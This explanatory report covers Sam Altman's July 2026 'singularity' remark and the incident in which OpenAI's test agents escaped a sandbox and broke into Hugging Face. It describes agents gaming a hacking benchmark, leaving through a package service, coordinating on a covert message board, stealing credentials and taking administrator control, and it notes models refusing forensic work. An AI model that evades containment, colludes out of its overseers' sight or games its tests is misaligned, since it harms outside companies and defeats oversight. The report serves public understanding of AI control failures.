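# Sam Altman's July 2026 singularity remark and the OpenAI sandbox escape disclosed days earlier

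## What happened in July 2026, and in what order?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed computer environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No one had directed them to attack a real company. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Both companies refer to the escape and break-in as a single incident, which OpenAI (2026) described as unprecedented.

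On Saturday 25 July, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he expected the result to be very good for the world. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge defined the singularity in 1993 as the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves faster than people can predict or control. *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), which disputes Altman's remark, is the source for this account of Vinge's definition.

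The disclosure and the podcast both concerned OpenAI, came out four days apart and touched on the same worry. Vinge's singularity includes a loss of human control over machines, and OpenAI had just reported that its own models had got past the controls around them. On Monday 27 July, the American broadcaster ABC covered the podcast in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) and mentioned the hack in the line directly under the headline. A local ABC station ran the article again on its site the next day. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, published on the 27th in the business magazine Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) cited the incident as a reason Altman might have a point, then quoted an analyst who thought it did not prove him right.

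### The companies and the investigators

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity, and the nonprofit still governs the company, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a page about one of his talks. From 2014 to 2019 he was also president of Y Combinator, a programme that backs young technology companies.

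Hugging Face runs a site where researchers and companies publish AI models, small applications, and datasets for training and testing models. Its servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. The intrusion began in that processing, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI says its models inferred that a site of this kind might hold material about the test they were taking.

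METR and Redwood Research, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes as independent research firms, later examined how the models had behaved. Two people from METR and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the models' activity. It kept the right to remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

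### Agents, sandboxes, benchmarks and reward hacking

An ordinary chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent is the same sort of model running in a loop with tools. Given a task, it picks an action, such as running a command or opening a file, then uses the result to pick the next action. It repeats this for many steps without new human instructions. Some of the agents in the incident ran for days.

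A sandbox is a closed computer environment that keeps a program away from the internet and other systems so that it can be tested without doing harm. OpenAI's sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud, and the company uses them for routine work as well as dangerous work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of an agent editing a slide presentation. The company switches off internet access for some tasks, and in most settings it also intends agents to have no contact with one another. The sandboxes in the July tests had one opening, a service on OpenAI's own network from which agents could fetch software packages, and the agents escaped through it.

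A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that testers use to compare AI models. The benchmark in this case was ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes 898 tasks built from real security flaws in everyday programs, browser software and the core of the Linux operating system. To pass a task, the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack and bring back a hidden piece of text, the "flag", as evidence that the attack worked. Some tasks may have no known solution.

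OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters that stop its public products from helping with serious hacking. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, which would not have been possible if they refused many of the tasks. The agents in the incident had therefore been assigned to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face.

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the makers of a task did not intend. In one common form of training, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely next time. The reward only approximates what the makers want, so a model can sometimes score well without doing it. OpenAI illustrates this with a boat-racing game in which an AI player learned to hit the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the course. Most cases with language models are similarly mundane, such as looking up the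 answer on a public website. OpenAI applies the same term to its agents' attempts to cheat on ExploitGym.

Two OpenAI models took part in the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market but ran with reduced safeguards for the test. The other, an internal research model of comparable size, carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things, and only a small number of employees used it. The 21 July disclosure called it a "pre-release model", but a week later OpenAI corrected this, saying it was a research prototype that the company had never intended to release.

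### The calendar

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in OpenAI's hacking tests reach the internet. | OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent. | Hugging Face |
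| 19 July | Alerts at OpenAI show suspicious activity on its own network. | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the Hugging Face attack. | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were behind the attack. | OpenAI |
| 25 July | *Relentless* publishes the interview with Altman. | Riemer and Peter |
| 27 and 28 July | Press reports link the remark and the incident. | ABC News; Quiroz-Gutierrez; Zahn |
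| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs. | Fortune |

Some accounts start on 9 July instead of 8 July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

OpenAI's agents had also reached the internet against the company's intentions before 8 July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the software-package service, asking other agents for a file it lacked. More notes followed, and the service became a message board for agents that had no permission to talk to each other. On 26 May, agents used the same service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights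 over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and closed the routes it knew about, which incidentally wiped the message board. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the following evening the agents had a new board and a new way out. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response. It also says that the people handling the July outage did not know what the board was or why it mattered.

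Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its staff detected and contained the intrusion in the week of 13 July, called in outside forensic specialists and reported it to the police. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack, though it could not identify the model the system used.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged an odd use of credentials inside its research network, and investigators traced this to an ExploitGym run. They saw no link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They alerted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its clean-up. Hugging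 Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July, eight days after the agents' last activity on Hugging Face's systems and five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

Some of these dates are better documented than others. Events up to 13 July can be checked against several records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the attacker took between 9 and 13 July, and Wijk and his two co-authors worked from the agents' transcripts for much the same period. The dates of the disclosures, the podcast and the press reports are on the public record. Information about what happened inside OpenAI between 17 and 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The security firm CrowdStrike helped it validate key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI ran its investigation or see its report before publication.

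On 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI described a separate incident in which a pre-release model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused that model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

OpenAI kept adding to its account after the disclosure. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the internal research model's family of models, although it found and stopped one further version on 29 July. On 25 July, the day the podcast came out, it halted all remaining training and use of the internal research model itself. In updates on 28 and 29 July, it issued the correction about the "pre-release model" and announced the outside review by METR and Redwood Research. Some findings came out at Black Hat, a computer security conference, before the two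 full reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside reviewers' was 91.

Altman discussed the singularity again in another podcast, released on 6 December. This time he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) in Newsweek.

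## What did Altman say, and what did he mean by it?

Altman made the July remark on *Relentless*, in an interview about starting companies. The host, Ti Morse, talks at length with founders and investors, many of whom build physical things. The episodes before and after Altman's were about nuclear reactors and drones, and Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was a guest in December 2025. Morse (2026) released the Altman episode as *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup*. It runs just under 70 minutes, and much of it is about founders, management and OpenAI's business. According to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), Altman said at about minute 48 that OpenAI had "badly undershot" on computing power, and at about minute 55 he discussed the decision to close its video product, Sora.

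### The remark in context

The singularity passage begins at about 16 minutes and 46 seconds, according to *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026), an article on the Turkish site Teknoblog. Press reports quoted the passage in pieces, but a Taiwanese-style Chinese translation by the blogger Roger, in *Sam Altman:AI 時代如何創立新創公司*, gives it as one continuous answer, which shows how the pieces fit together.

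Altman made the remark while explaining what drives him. He said that this was the most interesting and important work he could imagine, and then, in Quiroz-Gutierrez's quotation, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." He said that ten years earlier it had seemed very unlikely, a distant dream at best. Now he was living in the moment that he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", in ABC News's wording. He said he had been waiting for it his whole life, expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", and was excited to get to work on it.

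Altman made the remark in an answer about motivation. In Roger's version of the passage, Altman does not define the singularity, offer a test for whether it has begun or point to a particular model as evidence. ABC News introduced the remark as a claim that AI had reached the threshold at which it can improve itself. That is a common meaning of "singularity", but Altman did not say it in the passage.

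Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing". In Roger's excerpts, Altman says he had long pursued a single goal, creating abundant intelligence, and had never felt tempted to reconsider it. Together, these statements suggest he now thought that goal was close enough to start thinking about what comes after it.

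In Roger's excerpts, Altman said that abundant intelligence would bring extraordinary prosperity as long as it did not come with strange concentrations of power or a new kind of authoritarianism. The English-language reports left out that condition. Altman also expected difficulties on the way to a good outcome.

This condition helps to explain his criticism of competitors. Altman said that "some of the alternative visions painted by other companies are quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. ABC News took him to be criticising rivals' warnings about AI. But The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, whose writer watched the full interview, reports that he mainly feared a few companies or people deciding to control the technology on everyone else's behalf. It says he raised this fear as he made the lunch-table comparison.

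He put the point more fully on another podcast a few days later. *Altman Calls for Pacing AI Development* (Park, 2026), an article whose byline suggests that a machine wrote it, quotes him as "terrified" of a world in which people use real fears about AI to argue that "Only this small group of people can have it because it's too dangerous". The "terrifying" visions on *Relentless* were therefore probably of a few firms controlling AI, rather than of AI escaping human control, the fear that the incident had just raised.

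### What he meant by "singularity"

The rest of the interview gives a better idea of his meaning than the passage itself. Altman told founders to rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI models improve as developers use more computing power and data. He said they should plan now for things that are impossible or too expensive this month but will be feasible in two or four years. He thought markets had still not adjusted to the continued exponential growth in models' capabilities. After chatbots and coding agents, he expected the next big product to be an agent that works continuously, like a chief of staff or a colleague.

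Altman did not expect ordinary economic life to end. In an answer excerpted by Roger, he discussed the old promise that technology would bring a four-hour working week. He doubted that AI would fulfil it either, because people always want more, compare themselves with others and like to be useful. He expected competition to continue.

Altman was telling founders that one trend is predictable enough to build a company on, whereas Vinge described an unpredictable future. OpenAI plans on the same basis as Altman's advice. In the spring of 2026, he said the company had signed 20-year power and land agreements.

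Küstür attributes to Altman an explicitly gradual view, in which AI overtakes people at one mental task after another, such as programming or scientific research, and society soon treats each new ability as normal. This view isn't spelled out in the passage that Roger translated, and "This is the moment" sounds more like the announcement of a date. But it matches what Altman had written a year earlier.

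In June 2025 Altman published a blog post called "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also acknowledged that robots were not yet walking the streets and that science still could not answer many basic questions. He expected extraordinary abilities to become routine, so people would live through the change without a clear break.

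If the singularity is a long exponential rise, it has no natural starting point. An exponential curve grows by the same proportion in every period, so the past looks flat and the future looks steep from any point on it, whether 2025 or 2026. Someone who uses the word this way can say "we are in it" without naming a threshold, and no single measurement would disprove the claim.

Altman was already describing the idea in mild terms in 2017. In a blog post that year, "The Merge", he wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. They could either serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Merging might mean electrodes in the brain or becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, which quotes the post, argues instead that his utopia would involve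 the complete disappearance of humanity.

By the spring of 2026, Altman had come close to the July wording. At a conference run by the payments company Stripe, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, told him that Stripe had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity began on 1 January, making that day the 119th. "It does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff," Altman replied, adding that he would not fight the date. The transcript, *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), also records his reasons. Models had become very good around the turn of the year, especially at coding, and each week now felt a little different from the one before. They seemed to him to have hit "some threshold". He based this on his own experience and on watching other people use the models, and gave no measure of the threshold.

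Altman's July remark, then, was new mostly in its wording. On *Relentless* he used the word "singularity" himself, in the present tense and apparently without irony. He does not seem to have announced a new discovery or changed his forecast. According to a headline in Fortune's list of July 2026 stories, he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2030. If he thought this was still to come, he cannot have meant that machines had already overtaken people in general, as Vinge's definition requires.

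By December, Altman was again describing the singularity as still to come. He used the phrase "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders reports, alongside a discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one again. Altman said his confidence that OpenAI could "push the button" on the full process without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but wanted limits on how fast and how far the process could go. He also wanted governments to limit how intelligent models may become relative to people, so that humans could still understand the future and predict it well.

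Altman did not mention these worries in the July passage. The models had not become weaker between July and December, so he probably used the word in July for the steep part of a curve that he thought he was already on, and in December for a more dangerous stage that had not yet begun.

### What he said about the incident

Altman probably did not discuss the incident at any length on *Relentless*. It does not appear in Roger's summary and excerpts, or among the ten points that The VC Corner's writer took from the interview. ABC News and Quiroz-Gutierrez both covered the remark and the incident together, so they had good reason to quote anything he said about the incident, but neither did. He may still have mentioned it in passing. The release date also does not show what he knew when Morse interviewed him.

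The episode included some unease about what AI might do. According to The VC Corner, Altman compared AI to a genie that is close to granting enormous wishes. The comparison ends with people getting their wish and being unsure what they have unlocked. His example was mathematics, where a model had solved a decades-old problem within days, faster than the field could absorb it.

He spoke directly about the incident on *Invest Like the Best*, a podcast hosted by Patrick O'Shaughnessy. A summary in Ground News' *Sam Altman is ready to decelerate* says the interview was published on 28 July, three days after the *Relentless* episode. Colossus's show notes list the incident and what it means for the pace of AI development among the topics. Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". Park also quotes him describing "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident".

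He concluded from this that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities. NDTV's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, 1,000+ Tech Staffers Back Slowing AI Development* reports that he had never acknowledged this before. Park contrasts it with Altman's response to a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Altman said lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

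Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that Altman's use of the word "pace" may have been alluding to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in favour of a US-led effort to manage the speed of AI development. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had backed the letter by that week. Altman had not signed it at that point, though OpenAI's corporate account had shared it with what looked like an endorsement.

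By Park's account, Altman wanted AI companies to create independent organisations to evaluate the security of models and the companies' approach to safety. He did not conclude that governments should take charge. He thought much of the talk about safety was well-founded, but that some of it came from people who wanted to concentrate power, perhaps without fully realising it. After the incident, he therefore still feared control by a small group, but now also worried about the models themselves.

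Altman later linked the incident to OpenAI's decisions to slow parts of its most advanced research and delay a major run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards successful attempts. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he said in an interview with Sources, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*.

At a G20 summit on innovation in early September, Altman told Axios (2026) that he suspected progress on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) would determine OpenAI's pace from then on. When Hugging Face came up, he resisted treating it as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto". He said "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and argued for caution because of the speed of progress and because models were becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities".

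This is the closest Altman came to connecting the incident with the idea behind his July remark, but he did not present the break-in as proof that the singularity had arrived. He treated rapid progress as more important than the break-in. He was also still optimistic, telling Axios, "I don't want to go too doomer here," and saying that things had gone better so far than people had expected.

In October, Altman discussed sandboxes on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The show's summary of the episode, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), describes containing superhuman models as an unsolved safety dilemma and attributes the explanation to Altman. Collison also asked whether training models in hacking had been a mistake. Altman first acknowledged that a *Saturday Night Live* sketch about AI companies warning of dangers they are creating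 had a point. He accepted that "Who asked for this? Why are you doing this?" was a fair question to put to an industry whose models are good at hacking. He said AI companies had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's possible harms were worth the risk.

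## What did OpenAI's models do?

OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside the computers that run Hugging Face's live service. They ran their own code on dozens of servers, copied private source code, and collected passwords and digital access keys. OpenAI discovered its part in this break-in only while dealing with a second one, on its own network.

### The way out of the test

OpenAI places several protections around the models its customers use. Standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, a second model can review risky actions before they happen, and filters block requests for serious hacking. OpenAI used none of these in the July tests. It also did not run the monitors that scan its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, although it already used them on many training runs.

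Running the test without monitors is harder to excuse than running it without the filters. The filters would have spoiled the test, but monitoring would still have let the agents attempt every task. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may overstate how well monitoring would have worked at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it with this kind of behaviour in mind.

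Without those protections, only the sandbox and the network controls around it confined the agents. OpenAI had rebuilt the software-package service after the outage in early July, but the new version kept the agents off the internet for less than two days. The first outside site they reached was an open-source project's public bug tracker. They then began using the service to search Hugging Face for material about their tasks.

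On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual computers that contained their sandboxes. One tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. It then got out through the package service.

Accounts differ on the date of the escape partly because they count from different steps. OpenAI counts from the agents' first contact with an outside site on 8 July, while Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) puts the attempt to break out at around 9 July. Hugging Face's record relies on logs from an outside computer the agents used as a base, so it would not show their first steps. The date also depends on the time zone, because the first connection came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, which was late afternoon on 7 July in California.

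### From the internet to Hugging Face's servers

On 9 July, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, had left open to the internet without a login. The application ran CyberGym, a related test of hacking ability. The agent took control of it to look for an answer that an earlier test-taker might have left there. It found nothing useful but kept its access, and agents later used the application to attack Hugging Face.

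Other agents had meanwhile turned to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold test material. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a dataset that anyone could download. It checked that the credentials allowed changes to the site and posted them on the message board for other agents to use.

The break-in itself began on Saturday 11 July, when an agent uploaded a dataset designed to mislead the servers that process users' files. A server responded by returning confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. The agents could not yet give the servers commands, but about eleven and a half hours later, one of them did so by exploiting another flaw that Hugging Face had not known about. Less than 13 hours after that, agents had expanded their control from one small part of the system to administrator-level access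 across several groups of servers.

Hundreds of agents took part in the attack. It went faster because agents posted stolen credentials and working methods on the message board, so an agent in a separate test could start where another had stopped.

On 12 and 13 July, the agents used stolen credentials to connect the hijacked Modal application to Hugging Face's private network and downloaded source code through that connection. One agent also changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's software. The proposal set off some automatic checks, but the change never became part of the live product.

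Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, thought the agent had been fairly cautious. It "wasn't trying to break things", he told Forlini (2026). He said that whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud provider, it used a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out.

### The scale of the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups of related actions. Some took place outside the company's systems, because the count begins on 9 July, two days before the agents got in. The true total was probably higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

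OpenAI later said the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys for outside services.

Hugging Face's defences blocked 84 operations aimed at stores of credentials and keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents still opened one stored file that contained 136 keys.

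The agents took much less from customers. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, all of whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of searches. The material they took included a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, which they copied back to OpenAI's test environment.

Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, or with the software it distributes. Many companies build products from what they download there, so a hidden change to a popular model could have spread widely. But according to OpenAI, the agents did use public datasets on the site to pass commands to the servers they controlled and to store stolen material. In one case they encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset.

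One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reused an attack method that had already worked and ran code on a different server, where Hugging Face's controls blocked its requests for wider access. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. With its safeguards lowered, a model already on the market could therefore follow the internal research model's route into Hugging Face.

### How Hugging Face found out

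Hugging Face spotted the attack with a security system that collects signals of unusual activity and uses a language model to separate the serious ones from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the break-in. Staff then closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

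Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. Because the agents had done most of their damage over a weekend, the change suggests that the company had responded more slowly than it wanted.

To work out what had happened, Hugging Face wanted AI models to read the attacker's logs. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from a hacker.

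Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which has published the trained model for anyone to download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, so neither the logs nor the stolen credentials in them left the company. The agents had encrypted much of their material, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of it. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

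In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that one of the most infuriating parts of the story was that OpenAI's models had attacked with reduced safeguards, while Hugging Face could not get full help from the best commercial models. He thought restrictions meant to make people safer might be having the opposite effect. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

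The case was also relevant to a ban on open-source models that the Trump administration was then considering, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller use of its models, but a company that has not joined such a programme before an attack could face the same refusals.

The models behind the attack belonged to OpenAI, which had reduced their safeguards itself. Hugging Face did not yet know this when it published its disclosure on 16 July, and it wrongly suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It did notice that the attacker seemed to be built on software for security research, which turned out to be a good clue.

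### Other services and OpenAI's own network

The agents are known to have broken into only one outside company's platform, Hugging Face's. They also logged in to one account on each of four other services, using credentials that were already public. OpenAI says they used one account as a relay for the attack and another for storage, and only read information in the other two. They also passed data through public websites without breaking into them.

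Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that an agent had hacked one of the company's customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Hugging Face then amended its report to make clear that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. The vulnerability was in the customer's unprotected application.

The breach of OpenAI's own network was worse. On 13 July, the day Hugging Face shut them out, agents again gained administrator rights over the package service. They had also replaced its stored copy of a trusted CyberGym program with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test had run the replacement.

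The most serious break-in at OpenAI came on 19 July. At 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged an unusual use of credentials. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. They took full control of a machine that ran the package service and gained administrator rights over a group of research servers. They also created connections that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. At 17:34, the agents solved one of the hacking challenges in the way its makers had intended.

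A separate test that day involved yet another internal model. It came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, but had been trained differently. Its agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

### How OpenAI made the connection

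OpenAI could have connected the events sooner. By 17 July it had read Hugging Face's disclosure and knew that intruders had gained administrator rights over its own package service less than two weeks earlier. But it contacted Hugging Face only as a possible victim, and its hacking tests continued for two more days.

Reuters reported on 25 July that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and contacted the FBI. Its sources said that OpenAI staff had found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish why they had looked. OpenAI reported in August that the automatic alert on the 19th had prompted the search.

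The connection became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials. Both companies had also found the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called the exchange over the credentials his favourite detail of the story.

The alert that led OpenAI to Hugging Face therefore came from the later attack on OpenAI's own network. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role. Hugging Face might also have discovered it first, because its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server.

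### The signs that OpenAI missed

Several parts of the July attack had appeared in May. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It attacked the package service to try to reach the internet. The attempt failed, but the agent discovered that it could save files on the service, which later made the message board possible.

On 13 May, an agent with permission to use the internet searched Hugging Face for a missing file, using a publicly exposed credential. On 26 May, agents in another project found six such credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small program there that relayed their internet traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected with the July attack, but it shows that OpenAI's agents were already using strangers' credentials to look for missing material on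 Hugging Face two months earlier.

Staff saw some of the signs at the time, including the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. But OpenAI pieced together much of what happened only afterwards, so it would be unfair to count every event as a warning that staff ignored.

When staff investigated the 27 June alert, they found ExploitGym agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's research network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Staff still let the test continue, and by 29 June agents were running their own code on the package service.

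The outage of 4 July led to an internal investigation, which found that agents had compromised the service, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators found an unauthorised administrator account, along with added programs that could run commands. OpenAI removed the shared credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw before restarting the hacking tests.

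Other staff had seen the message board in May and June, so the company seems to have had the information it needed, but that information had not reached the leaders who handled the outage. Those leaders fixed a security flaw in a piece of software, but the larger problem was that the agents were looking for such flaws and sharing what they found.

Wiping the board did not solve that problem either. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while the board was in use, and agents running on that model soon built a new board.

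Under a stricter rule, OpenAI staff must now pause any activity that triggers one of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the test 11 days before the July escape if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

The volume of testing may partly explain the lapses. People familiar with the company's testing told Reuters that it often runs several tests at once, each producing so much data that employees struggle to watch them all in real time. But the volume does not explain the decision of 27 June, when the monitoring worked and people looked at its findings.

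### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI's main statements about the incident differ on several points.

| Subject | 21 July | 28 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main model | A "pre-release" model, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol | An internal prototype never meant for release | An internal research model of similar size to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Number of models | A "combination", with two described | No fuller list | Two at Hugging Face, and another internal model on OpenAI's network |
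| Route to the internet | The package service, then other parts of the research network | The package service | The package service, with the later takeover of research servers as a separate event |
| Other outside accounts | No mention | Four accounts on four services | More detail on the storage account and the Modal application |
| Earlier warning signs | No mention | No mention | Events from April to July, some of which staff saw |

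The change in how OpenAI described the main model mattered commercially. "Pre-release" suggested a product on its way to customers, and OpenAI was then seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model. The correction said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in "exploiting Hugging Face". It did not cover the break-in on OpenAI's own network. The August report disclosed that a model related to Astra had a role in that break-in. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the July correction would not have learned of the connection to Astra.

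OpenAI's first statement also said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before the alert.

Both companies published while they were still investigating, so some revision was to be expected. Hugging Face also made corrections. According to Dubach, it changed its description of how long the attack had lasted and replaced a statement that the five datasets held test answers with a less firm one about an apparent connection.

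OpenAI staff had seen some of the early signs before the company made its first statement, though the executives who approved that statement may not have known about them. OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune. On 26 August it acknowledged the missed signals, writing in its technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have".

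## Why did the models do it?

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 21 July. It said its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", a test they were taking, and had broken into Hugging Face to take the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Fortune (2026) repeated both points the same day.

The reports of 26 August confirmed that the agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, but revised the rest of the earlier account. About two days before they broke into Hugging Face, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. Most of them seem to have joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked.

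### The outside investigation

This correction comes mainly from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July and gave them about 280 transcripts that its staff had selected. The three warned OpenAI that they might be missing important events. OpenAI checked and found the selection covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It invited them back twice in August, and on the last visit it gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

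They had about 1,300 transcripts, some of which appeared in both sets. Each included the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also had a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to a specific action and six to a likely author. Their record of who wrote what between 7 and 13 July is therefore close to complete.

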